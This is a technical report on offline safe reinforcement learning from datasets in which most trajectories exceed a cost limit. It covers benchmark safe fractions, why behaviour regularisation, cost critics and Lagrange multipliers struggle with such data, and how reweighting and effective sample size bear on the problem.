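# Offline safe reinforcement learning from datasets with few safe trajectories

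## Safe and unsafe trajectories in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback on their results, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns a decision rule from a fixed set of recordings of earlier behaviour and cannot test anything while it learns. Offline safe reinforcement learning also requires the rule to keep some measured harm, such as collisions, within a limit. The approach suits robots, vehicles and other settings in which mistakes during training would be expensive or dangerous. It becomes difficult when most of the recordings exceed the limit, because the program must then learn safe behaviour from mostly unsafe examples.

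### The constrained decision problem

In a driving simulator, a program controls a car. At each time step, the program receives a *state*, which describes the car's speed, its position on the road and the vehicles around it. The program then chooses an *action*, which is a setting for the steering and the throttle. The simulator returns the next state and two numbers, a reward and a cost. The *reward* measures progress towards the destination. The *cost* is 1 if the car hit something, left the road or drove too fast during that step, and 0 otherwise.

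A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one drive from start to finish, and its *trajectory*, τ, is the full record of its states, actions, rewards and costs. The trajectory's *return*, R(τ), is the sum of its rewards, and C(τ) is the sum of its costs.

Researchers treat this as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and a separate cost that must stay within a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as finding the policy π with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]$, among those whose expected cost satisfies

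$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

where κ is the cost limit. No amount of extra progress buys permission to exceed κ.

The limit κ applies to a policy's average cost, but each recorded trajectory is labeled individually, as safe if C(τ) is at most κ and unsafe otherwise. A safe policy can therefore produce many unsafe trajectories. For example, if half of a policy's drives have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 30, the average is 15. The policy satisfies a limit of 20, although half its drives are unsafe.

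Both expectations in the objective are over drives that the *new* policy would make, but an offline learner has only trajectories from the *behaviour policy*, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data, which is usually unknown. After training, researchers run the finished policy in the simulator and divide its average episode cost by the limit κ to get the *normalised cost*. A value of at most 1 counts as safe, so an average cost of 30 against a limit of 20 gives 1.5, which is unsafe. Liu and colleagues add a small positive constant to both the average cost and κ so that the ratio still works when κ is zero.

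### Copying the data and departing from it

The simplest way to use recordings is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning that imitates the recorded actions. The learner adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, which makes the recorded actions more probable. If 60% of the recorded drivers cut a certain corner, a well-fitted clone cuts it about 60% of the time. Cloning uses neither reward nor cost, so it imitates good and bad driving alike.

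BC-Safe takes the obvious approach of discarding every trajectory whose cost exceeds κ and cloning the rest. Liu and colleagues use it as a baseline alongside BC-All, which clones every trajectory.

To improve on the behavior in its dataset, a learner must evaluate actions, and most methods do this by training functions that predict future outcomes. One function predicts the return that will follow an action in a given state, and another, the *cost critic*, predicts the cost. The training target for each function is the reward or cost observed at one step plus the function's own prediction for the next step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this fails when the policy in training proposes an *out-of-distribution action*, one that the data rarely or never contain in that state. The prediction for that action is little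 better than a guess, and the update rule carries the error back to earlier states.

Unlike an online learner, an offline learner cannot try an action to find out what happens. Because it looks for actions with high predicted return and low predicted cost, it tends to pick those whose return is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated. For example, if nobody in the recordings ever overtook on a blind bend, the cost critic may assign the manoeuvre a low cost by accident, and nothing in the data will correct it. The usual safeguard is to hold the new policy close to the behaviour policy, but this helps only if the behaviour policy is itself safe.

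### The safe fraction

The *safe fraction* is the share of a dataset's trajectories that are safe at a given κ. It belongs to the data and the limit together. An invented set of 1,000 drives makes the point:

| Episode cost | Drives | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 20 | 2% |
| 11 to 20 | 130 | 15% |
| 21 to 40 | 250 | 40% |
| over 40 | 600 | 100% |

The same recordings are 40% safe at a limit of κ = 40, 15% safe at κ = 20, and only 2% safe at κ = 10. This gives BC-Safe 400 drives to learn from at the loosest limit and 20 at the strictest. Saying that a dataset contains few safe trajectories is therefore incomplete without the limit. It also helps to give the dataset's size, since 2% of 100,000 drives would still be 2,000.

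The safe or unsafe label does not show how far a trajectory exceeds the cost limit. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, note that a trajectory with cost 26 against a limit of 25 counts as fully unsafe. A trajectory with cost 200 gets the same label. Two datasets with the same fraction of safe trajectories can therefore differ greatly in how far their unsafe trajectories exceed the limit.

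### Kinds of imbalance

Papers use "imbalance" for several problems that need different remedies. An *unsafe majority* means that fewer than half of the trajectories are safe. A *low-return majority* means that most trajectories do the task badly, whatever their cost. For example, a log of cars driving at walking pace may be perfectly safe but nearly useless. A *gap* is a nearly empty region in a plot of the trajectories' returns against their costs. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, built "hybrid" datasets with such a gap, where few trajectories have medium return and medium cost. A driving dataset with this gap would contain timid drives and reckless drives but hardly any brisk, lawful ones in between.

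Jiang and colleagues use "imbalanced" in yet another sense, for datasets in which the behaviour policy visits some states constantly and others rarely, following a power law. The expert behaviour lies in the rarely visited states. Their definition does not involve cost. This report concerns datasets in which most trajectories are unsafe, although real datasets can combine this with any of the other kinds of imbalance.

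A majority of unsafe trajectories does the most damage when the unsafe behaviour earns high returns. Yao and colleagues capture this by comparing the behaviour policy with π\*, the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy the cost limit κ. A policy is *tempting* if its expected return is higher than that of π\*, and *conservative* if its expected return and expected cost are both lower than those of π\*. A dataset is called tempting or conservative if the policy that produced it is.

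Every tempting policy exceeds the limit κ. By definition it earns more reward than π\*, so if it also respected κ, it would itself be the best safe policy, which contradicts the choice of π\*. Imitating a tempting dataset gives a policy that performs well but is unsafe, while imitating a conservative one gives a policy that is safe but performs poorly.

Some data are neither tempting nor conservative. For example, a driver who crashes often and also makes slow progress exceeds the cost limit but earns less reward than π\*. Such data can still form an unsafe majority, but they should be easier to handle, because their low reward and high cost are both reasons not to copy them.

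### Why this differs from class imbalance in classification

An imbalance between safe and unsafe trajectories only loosely resembles the old problem of rare classes in supervised learning. A classifier trained on 1,000 scans, only 20 of them diseased, may learn to label every scan healthy. One standard response is to show it the rare scans more often.

Each trajectory is labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, but the policy learns from single steps. Many navigation trajectories in the standard benchmark run for up to 1,000 steps. If each violation adds a cost of 1, a 1,000-step trajectory with a cost of 26 contains 974 steps without a violation. Most of its actions may be worth copying, and the label doesn't identify the ones that aren't. The mistake may also come before the step that incurs the cost, as when a car takes a turn too fast and leaves the road several steps later.

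An action also affects the states that follow, whereas a classifier's misreading of one scan does not affect the next. If a cloned driver steers slightly wide, the car enters a state that the recorded drivers seldom reached, where the clone had less data to learn from and is more likely to err again. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) identifies these compounding errors as a weakness of behaviour cloning, especially over long episodes. The same dependence complicates resampling. Jiang and colleagues found that drawing some recorded steps more often than others could make an offline learner worse, which they attribute to the resulting change in the behaviour policy that the data represent.

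Finally, the learner needs trajectories that are both safe and successful at the task, and these are scarcer than safe trajectories overall. A safe trajectory may come from a car that barely moved, so the rare class is not necessarily the desired one. This differs from medical classification, where the classifier needs to recognise the rare diseased scans.

### How unsafe majorities arise

Some researchers collect unsafe data on purpose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) describes a method whose cost critic needs wide coverage of unsafe trajectories to learn to recognise dangerous actions. Its dataset has two million steps. Half come from experience stored while a learning algorithm was training, and half from random actions, added because the failures in the stored experience were too similar.

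In other cases the task itself pushes good performers over the line. Yao and colleagues give the formulas for the Circle tasks, in which a robot earns reward for moving along a circle. Leaving aside a term specific to each robot, the reward for a step is

$$r = \frac{-y\,v_x + x\,v_y}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - \text{radius}\right|}$$

where x and y give the robot's position and $v_x$ and $v_y$ its velocity. The top of the fraction grows with speed around the centre, and the bottom is smallest exactly on the circle. The cost is 1 whenever |x| exceeds a boundary, and the circle extends past that boundary on both sides. A robot that follows the circle faithfully collects the highest reward and a cost on every lap.

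The limit can also be set after the data is collected. Trajectories from a policy trained under a loose limit become unsafe when someone applies a stricter limit to the same data. This happens routinely with the datasets used in most of the field's experiments.

### The DSRL datasets

Liu and colleagues released DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the standard public collection, in 2023. It contains just over 75,000 trajectories across 38 tasks in three simulators, with 651 to 5,728 trajectories per task.

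Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of the tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) summarises its navigation tasks as requiring a robot to complete an objective while avoiding hazard regions. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost above a set speed. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight Run and Circle tasks, which have shorter episodes. In Run, a robot must move forward without speeding or leaving a safe region. The remaining nine tasks come from the driving simulator MetaDrive and combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. In these tasks, collisions, leaving the road and speeding incur cost.

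To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained a range of safe reinforcement learning algorithms on the tasks while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and kept the policies fairly random so that they would continue exploring. For MetaDrive, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver. They then merged the results and applied a density filter, which removes trajectories from regions where many have similar returns and costs. The filter makes the data more varied, but the fraction of safe trajectories in a DSRL dataset therefore describes the filtered data and does not measure how often the original policies broke any limit.

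Seo and colleagues published the safe fraction of all 38 datasets, at limits between 20 and 80 depending on the task. By their figures unsafe trajectories are the majority in 24 of the 38. The lowest safe fraction is 19%, for a Circle task called PointCircle1 at κ = 40. All nine MetaDrive datasets have a safe majority. Haroon and Fleming counted five of the Bullet-Safety-Gym datasets at the much stricter limit of 10, and the two sets of figures together show the dependence on κ in real benchmark data:

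| Task | Trajectories | Safe fraction, looser limit | Safe fraction, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 940 | 34% (κ = 40) | 9.0% |
| BallCircle | 886 | 43% (κ = 40) | 9.7% |
| CarCircle | 1,450 | 44% (κ = 40) | 11.4% |
| DroneRun | 1,990 | 47% (κ = 40) | 28.0% |
| CarRun | 651 | 72% (κ = 20) | 46.2% |

For BallRun the stricter limit cuts the number of safe trajectories from 315 to about 85.

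For each task, Seo and colleagues also counted how many unsafe trajectories have a return above the 90th percentile of safe trajectories. On the eight Circle tasks, between 60% and 96% do, as the reward formula suggests. On the twelve Goal, Button and Push tasks, in which a robot must reach a target, press a button or push an object, only 7% to 27% do. The safe fraction alone is a poor guide to how hard a dataset will be. In PointPush2, 62% of trajectories are unsafe, but only 7% of those exceed the threshold. One of the MetaDrive datasets is 63% safe, yet 89% of its unsafe trajectories exceed it.

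A trajectory in the Goal, Button and Push tasks can be safe by luck. Liu and colleagues explain that these tasks start from random layouts, which sometimes leave a clear path between the robot and its goal. The resulting trajectory has a high return and no cost, even if the policy was not careful. A safe label is therefore weaker evidence of safe behaviour in these tasks than in tasks with a fixed start.

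None of these safe fractions is as low as the 2% in the invented example, so researchers who want harder conditions remove data. Liu and colleagues supply a filter that produces a tempting dataset by discarding the higher-return trajectories from the lower half of the cost range. The remaining safe trajectories have low returns, while the unsafe ones have high returns. A companion filter discards the higher-return trajectories from the upper half instead, which produces a low-return dataset without this temptation. Yao and colleagues also built tempting datasets with sparse safe demonstrations from DSRL, and ran their main comparison on six of them at κ = 20.

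## How an unsafe majority disrupts training

Offline methods usually keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy as a precaution, but when most of the recorded behaviour is unsafe, this pulls the new policy towards unsafe actions. A shortage of safe data also makes the cost estimates less reliable. Many methods use those estimates to set the penalty on cost, so the penalty becomes less reliable too.

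### The pull towards common actions

Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, give the objective that most offline algorithms optimise, explicitly or implicitly, as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \hat{J}(\pi) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[\Delta(s,a)]$$

Here $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the policy's estimated return, D is the dataset, Δ measures how far the policy departs from a recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A simple choice for Δ is the squared distance between the policy's average action and the recorded one. Because α is the same for every recorded step, the most common kinds of steps dominate the penalty. If 95% of drivers take a corner at 80 km/h and 5% take it at 50 km/h, the penalty is smallest at 78.5 km/h.

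Hong and colleagues studied datasets with a few high-return trajectories among many low-return ones, but did not consider costs. Standard algorithms did not substantially improve on the average return of such data. The same problem should arise when most trajectories are unsafe, since the algorithms' penalty depends only on how common an action is in the data.

A single decision shows how strong the pull is. Suppose that a driver at a corner can brake, which is safe, or keep going, which is unsafe, and that β(a) is the share of recorded drivers who chose action a. If Δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best policy is proportional to β(a)exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value after subtracting the penalty on cost. The odds of braking are then

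$$\frac{\pi(\text{safe})}{\pi(\text{unsafe})} = \frac{\beta(\text{safe})}{\beta(\text{unsafe})}\,e^{x}, \qquad x = \frac{Q(\text{safe}) - Q(\text{unsafe})}{\alpha}$$

So x is the safe action's advantage divided by α, which in this role is called the temperature. To brake 95% of the time, the policy needs odds of 19 to 1:

| Share of recorded drivers who braked | x needed to brake 95% of the time | Probability of braking if x = 2.9 |
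|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 5% | 5.9 | 50% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 16% |

An advantage that is large enough with balanced data gives the safe action only even odds when 5% of the data are safe. On a drive with 20 such corners, where each corner taken unsafely adds a cost of 1, the average cost would be 1 with balanced data, 10 with 5% safe data and about 17 with 1%.

The required advantage is harder to reach when the data are tempting, meaning that unsafe behavior earns more reward. If continuing earns g more reward but incurs d more cost, and the penalty per unit of cost is λ, then x = (λd − g)/α. The penalty λd must exceed the extra reward g before it offsets any of the scarcity of safe examples.

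The required x grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold fall in the odds of safe data. Dividing the temperature by 2.6 would raise x from 2.9 to 7.5. This would solve the problem if Q were accurate, but it would also magnify errors in Q by the same factor, and those errors are likely to be largest for the rare safe action.

Yao and colleagues measured the combined effect on their six tempting datasets at κ = 20. They tested BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, two methods that keep the policy near the data and add an adjustable penalty on cost. Both exceeded the limit on every task, with normalised costs of 1.96 to 5.19 for BCQ-Lag and 2.84 to 8.44 for BEAR-Lag. Yao and colleagues attribute these violations to the pull towards the unsafe behaviour policy.

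Closeness to the data can only be part of the explanation, because it should not by itself make a policy less safe than a copy of the data. Plain behaviour cloning on the same data had normalised costs of 1.50 to 3.48, and the average cost was higher than the clone's on four of the six tasks for BCQ-Lag and on five for BEAR-Lag. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between the three training runs. The more likely causes are inaccurate cost estimates and a penalty too weak to restrain the search for reward.

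### A bound on the cost gap

Yao and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the learned policy's cost can differ from that of π\*, the best policy within the limit:

$$\left|V_c^{\pi} - V_c^{\pi^*}\right| \le \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big( D_{TV}(d^{D}, d^{*}) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{*}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi^{*}(\cdot|s))\big]\Big)$$

$V_c$ is a policy's expected total cost, with each step weighted γ times as heavily as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step, and $d^{D}$ and $d^{*}$ are the distributions of states in the data and under π\*. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

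The first term measures the mismatch in states and the second the mismatch in actions. Tempting data can make both large. Speeding drivers enter corners at speeds π\* never reaches, and a policy held close to their behaviour chooses different actions from π\* in the states π\* visits.

The bound is an upper limit on the gap, so a large mismatch makes a large gap possible but does not prove that the mismatch causes violations. The bound also applies in both directions, so a large gap could mean that the policy is much safer than π\*. The limit is often loose. If $C_{\max}$ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound multiplies the sum of the two distances by 200, while the discounted cost can never exceed 100. Once the distances add up to 0.5, the bound reaches 100 and rules nothing out.

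The derivation also has a gap. The proof first establishes the inequality with the learned policy's own state distribution instead of $d^{D}$. Yao and colleagues then substitute $d^{D}$, the data's distribution, asserting without proof that the learned policy's distribution generally lies between those of the data and π\*. That would be false for a policy that drives faster than anyone in the recordings, and bad estimates for out-of-distribution actions can cause this kind of failure.

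### Uniform constraints on skewed data

Applying a constraint with equal strength in every state causes a different problem when the data cover some states much better than others. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid of four rooms that a program must cross to reach a goal. The recorded controller chose the right move 10% of the time at first and 100% by the end. The data therefore contain many poor moves in the first room and a few near-perfect ones in the last.

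Conservative Q-learning lowers value estimates for actions outside the data. Jiang and colleagues trained it at two strengths. The weaker setting let the policy depart from the data and escape the first room, but the policy failed in the last room, where value estimates rested on few examples. The stronger setting succeeded in the last room but failed in the first because it kept the policy close to the poor moves in the data there.

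Their theorem generalises this example. It measures the skew by

$$C_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{d_\beta(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{d_\beta(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $s_1$ is a well-covered state, $s_2$ a poorly covered one, $d_\beta$ how often the behaviour policy visits a state, and D(s) how far the new policy departs from it there. Suppose that the visit frequencies are 0.01 and 0.0001. A uniform departure of 0.1 in both states gives a squared difference of about 810. Reducing the departure in the rare state to 0.001 brings it to zero.

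According to the theorem, when $C_{\text{diff}}$ is large, the learner needs a large α to be confident of not performing far worse than the behaviour policy. The greatest possible improvement over that policy shrinks as α rises, so a uniform constraint on very skewed data leaves almost no room to improve. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Singh and colleagues for this instead of proving it, and they describe that paper's setting as simpler, with evenly covered states.

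"Safety" in this theorem means only that the new policy's return does not fall more than a set amount below the behaviour policy's. The condition does not include cost, so a policy that crashes as often as the recorded drivers could satisfy it. The skew in state coverage also need not match the fraction of the data that is safe.

The result is relevant to a dataset with an unsafe majority when safe driving leads to different states than unsafe driving does, such as low speeds before a bend. Those states are rare in the data, so the policy should stay close to the recorded actions there and depart from them elsewhere. If safe and unsafe drivers pass through the same states and differ only in their actions, coverage may be even, and the single-corner calculation is the better guide.

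### Cost estimates that rest on little data

A cost critic learns partly from its own predictions, a procedure called bootstrapping. Its estimate for braking before a bend therefore depends on its estimate for entering the bend slowly, which depends on its estimate for leaving it slowly. If 20 of 1,000 recorded drivers brake, the critic learns each of these estimates from about 20 examples, compared with 980 for the estimates that follow from not braking. If half of those 20 drivers speed up again and crash later, the critic has only ten examples of braking followed by safe driving.

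Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, give an error bound that shows this dependence:

$$\left|Q_c - \hat{Q}_c\right| \le O\left(\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{B\,(V + \log(1/\delta))}{|D|}}\right)$$

$\hat{Q}_c$ is the critic's estimate and $Q_c$ is the true value. V measures the complexity of the critic's neural network, |D| is the number of recorded steps, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. B is an upper limit on the *density ratio*, which is how much more likely a state-action pair is under the learned policy than in the data.

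Suppose a policy reproduces the safest 2% of a dataset, and this 2% shares no state-action pairs with the rest. The policy's state-action pairs occur 50 times as often under the policy as in the data, so B is 50. The number of safe steps is then |D|/50, so adding more unsafe trajectories does not tighten the bound. If the policy takes an action that never appears in the data, no finite B exists and the bound does not apply.

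Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose and that B is hard to estimate. They state their bound for the largest error over all states and actions, but their coverage assumption controls only the average error over those the policy visits.

Direct measurements are scarcer. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, Jiang and colleagues tracked 500 state-action pairs near the start and 500 near the goal. Prediction errors were larger near the goal, where data were rare. This supports the general mechanism, although the predictions were of reward, not safety costs.

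In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and true total cost on several DSRL tasks and found a weak, unstable correlation. Their predictor does not bootstrap, and it scores whole trajectories to which a generative model has added random noise. The result shows cost can be hard to predict from these datasets, but the added noise may cause much of the error.

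Unreliable estimates can make a policy reckless or too cautious. Chen and colleagues tested constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which treats unfamiliar actions as costly, at κ = 10. Its normalised cost was 40.06 on CarButton1 and 19.03 on CarButton2. It was safe on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its rewards were just below zero. An unsafe majority is not the obvious cause of these low rewards, since the MetaDrive datasets are mostly safe at looser limits.

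### Penalties that depend on those estimates

Many methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, an adaptive penalty on each unit of cost. The learner looks for the policy that maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ) and repeatedly adjusts λ. Yang and colleagues use the standard update rule:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - \kappa)\}$$

$\hat{C}$ is the estimated episode cost of the current policy, and η is a step size. If κ is 20 and η is 0.01, an estimate of 30 raises λ by 0.1 and an estimate of 15 lowers it by 0.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price. If λ reacts too slowly, it allows violations, and if it reacts too strongly, it makes the policy overcautious.

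An online learner can measure $\hat{C}$ by running the policy, but an offline learner must estimate it with a cost critic. Suppose the true cost is 40, the critic predicts 15, and κ is 20. Then λ falls towards zero even though the policy is still unsafe. If the critic instead predicts at least 25 for every policy the learner can reach, λ grows without bound and the cost penalty eventually outweighs the reward.

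A shortcut in estimating $\hat{C}$ can cause the same runaway growth in λ. Yang and colleagues suggest computing $\hat{C}$ from a randomly sampled batch of the dataset. If the learner averages the recorded costs in that batch, it measures the cost of the behaviour policy. If the data's average cost were above κ, λ would then keep rising even after the new policy had become safe. Their version for several costs averages the critics' predictions instead.

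Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of the penalty's size by training with λ fixed at five settings, from 0 to 5. They used the DroneCircle task:

| Setting of λ | Reward, κ = 5 | Normalised cost, κ = 5 | Reward, κ = 40 | Normalised cost, κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 18.18 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| second | 0.86 | 16.52 | 0.87 | 2.21 |
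| third | 0.55 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

At κ = 40, raising λ by one step cuts the policy's cost from nearly twice the limit to almost zero and lowers reward from 0.82 to 0.52. None of the five settings uses most of the permitted cost without exceeding the limit. If an adaptive multiplier moved back and forth across such a threshold, the policy would alternate between unsafe and overcautious.

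Chemingui and colleagues also varied the highest λ available to their own method, which chooses among a few preset values during training. With a maximum of 2, normalised cost at κ = 5 was 8.07 on CarCircle and 13.32 on DroneCircle. A maximum of 5 reduced these to 0.11 and 0.23. A maximum of 10 brought both to zero but cut reward from 0.66 to 0.57 on CarCircle and from 0.49 to 0.37 on DroneCircle. Choosing a new λ every ten training steps worked best. Choosing after every step generally raised costs, and waiting 100 steps raised them sharply on DroneRun and DroneCircle.

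A larger penalty does not always help. Yang and colleagues subtracted weighted penalties for crashes and speeding from the reward in a MetaDrive task and raised the weight on crashes from 10 to 5,000. No setting reliably satisfied the constraints. They attribute the results' sensitivity to these weights to the composition of the data and to how the learner penalises out-of-distribution actions.

In the same study by Chemingui and colleagues, BEAR-Lag, a complete multiplier method, did badly under a strict limit. At κ = 5, it exceeded the limit on seven of eight tasks, with an average normalised cost of 30.17 on CarRun. On the other task, AntRun, it had no cost but a reward of only 0.02. The penalty seems to have stayed too low on CarRun and grown too high on AntRun, but this is an inference because the study does not report λ for BEAR-Lag. On DroneRun, the method had both a negative reward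 and almost 15 times the permitted cost, which neither a low nor a high penalty explains by itself. Scarcity of safe data cannot be the whole cause either, because CarRun has one of the higher safe fractions among these datasets.

Evidence of oscillation in λ itself comes mainly from online learning. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the oscillation with control theory. The standard update adds up past errors, so λ keeps rising while cost is above κ, even if cost is already falling fast. By the time cost reaches κ, λ is too high and the policy becomes overly cautious. λ then declines until violations return. Their proposed update also uses the current error and its rate of change.

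That remedy did not solve the problem, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares training curves and finds steadier values of λ with an augmented formula than with the standard one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the multiplier update with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. Smoother updates should help offline learners too, but they cannot correct a biased estimate of cost.

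### Small safe subsets and unstable results

BC-Safe only imitates trajectories within the cost limit κ, so it needs neither a critic nor a multiplier. A policy that imitated them perfectly would have an average cost of at most κ. But in tests by Chemingui and colleagues at κ = 5, BC-Safe exceeded the limit on seven of eight tasks. Its normalised cost was 4.72 on AntCircle and 4.50 on BallRun, where at most about 85 trajectories are safe at that limit.

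One explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of a few examples and then behaves badly in slightly different situations. Yang and colleagues likewise describe BC-Safe as limited by the quantity of safe samples. Their comparison uses the looser limits of the benchmark's standard protocol and includes seven of the same eight tasks. BC-Safe exceeded the limit on two of those seven tasks, compared with six of the same seven at κ = 5.

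A stricter limit κ changes two things at once, so this is not a controlled test of overfitting. It leaves fewer safe trajectories to copy, and it raises the normalised cost of any mistake. An average cost of 6 gives a normalised cost of 1.2 at κ = 5 but 0.3 at κ = 20. A cleaner experiment would hold κ fixed and vary only the number of safe trajectories.

Results also differ greatly between random seeds, the numbers that determine a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. Chemingui and colleagues used three seeds for each method. One method, CCAC, gives the cost limit to both its policy and its critics. On BallCircle, its normalised cost had a mean of 10.19 and a standard deviation of 17.65. Costs cannot be negative, so two of the three runs must have had almost no cost and the third about 30 times the limit.

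The same arithmetic applies to Chemingui and colleagues' method on DroneRun, where the mean cost was 0.68 and the standard deviation was 1.18. The mean counts as safe, but one of the three policies must have had about twice the permitted cost. Someone who trained only one policy could have ended up with that one. Scarce safe data are a plausible cause of this variation but not the only one, since CCAC's cost also varied widely on CarRun.

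### When more weight on safe data helps

Giving safe examples more weight in training counters the bias towards common actions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded drivers brake at the corner. Counting each of them 19 times gives them the same total weight as the 950 who don't brake, and the required x falls from 5.9 to 2.9.

If only two drivers brake, a weight of 499 still restores the balance, but the policy now depends on how those two people drive. The weight adds no information about what happens after braking, so the cost estimate remains poor, a multiplier that relies on it remains unreliable, and overfitting may get worse. If nobody brakes, weighting has no effect because there are no braking examples to weight.

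Yao and colleagues tested this distinction by weighting trajectories according to their return and cost. The approach worked on a dataset that covered the full range of returns and costs, but it did not work well on a tempting dataset, which they attribute to a lack of the necessary data. A theorem covered later in this report has a similar implication for policies that receive return and cost targets. It is stated in terms of *return–cost coverage*, the probability that the behaviour policy produces a trajectory with a given return and cost.

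A dataset can lack good safe trajectories and still contain the actions needed for one. For example, one driver may take the first half of a route quickly and safely and then crash, while another crashes early but drives the second half well. Both trajectories are unsafe, so a method that gives extra weight to safe trajectories would not give it to either of them. A learner could still combine the two good halves, which is known as *stitching*, if the first ends in a state where the second can begin.

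## Reweighting and resampling the data

When most trajectories in a dataset are unsafe, the simplest remedy is to weight the data differently in training. The data themselves and the rest of the learning algorithm can stay the same. How well this works depends on whether the weights apply to whole trajectories or single steps, and on whether the data contain behaviour worth emphasising.

### Weighted losses and weighted sampling

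A learner can multiply a trajectory's loss by a weight, or it can draw that trajectory more often. For behaviour cloning, the weighted loss is

$$L_w(\pi) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\ell_i(\pi)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cloning loss on trajectory i and $w_i$ is its weight. A learner that draws trajectory i with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ and leaves its loss unweighted has exactly the same expected loss. The two approaches therefore have the same best policy, and their updates agree on average.

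Single updates can still differ a lot. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trajectories are safe, each safe one has a weight of 49, and every update uses 50 trajectories. With uniform draws, 36% of updates contain no safe trajectory. An update that contains exactly one gives it as much weight as the other 49 together. With weighted draws, about half of each batch is safe, so the updates are steadier. But the 25 or so safe draws come from only 20 trajectories, so some are repeats.

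The equivalence also applies only to the weighted terms of the objective. If an objective combines an estimated return with a penalty for departing from the data, weighting the penalty alone is the same as resampling only the data used to compute the penalty. Hong and colleagues got better results by weighting both terms. They suggest that if only the penalty is weighted, the policy can exploit out-of-distribution actions in low-weight states, where the penalty is weak.

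Some methods reweight data implicitly. One adds a penalty for departing from an expert policy on a chosen subset of trajectories. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is equivalent to multiplying the subset's cloning loss by 1 plus the penalty's strength. Their result assumes that the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread and that the expert policy is learned by imitating the same subset. Under these assumptions, a penalty of strength 48 on the 20 safe trajectories would be equivalent to multiplying their cloning loss by 49.

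### Effective sample size

A weight of 49 on each of 20 safe trajectories gives them a total weight of 980, the same as 980 unsafe trajectories with a weight of 1. The *effective sample size* measures how much a set of weights concentrates training on a few examples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of trajectories. In the balanced example, the weights sum to 1,960 and their squares sum to 49,000, so the effective sample size is 1,960² / 49,000, or about 78. If the trajectories are independent and equally variable, an average over the weighted data is about as noisy as an average over 78 equally weighted trajectories.

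| Weight on each safe trajectory | Safe share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 640 |
| 49 | 50% | 78 |
| 931 | 95% | 22 |

As the weight grows, the effective sample size approaches 20, the number of trajectories BC-Safe would use. Collecting more unsafe data barely helps. With 9,980 unsafe trajectories instead of 980, a balancing weight of 499 gives an effective sample size of about 80.

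Even 78 can overstate what the learner knows about states that only the 20 safe drivers reach.

### Density-ratio weighting

The weights above depend on a label for each trajectory. Hong and colleagues proposed learning a separate weight for each recorded step, but they designed their method for reward alone.

The method starts from an imaginary dataset $D_w$ that a better policy might have produced. The weight of a step is the density ratio

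$$w(s,a) = \frac{D_w(s,a)}{D(s,a)}$$

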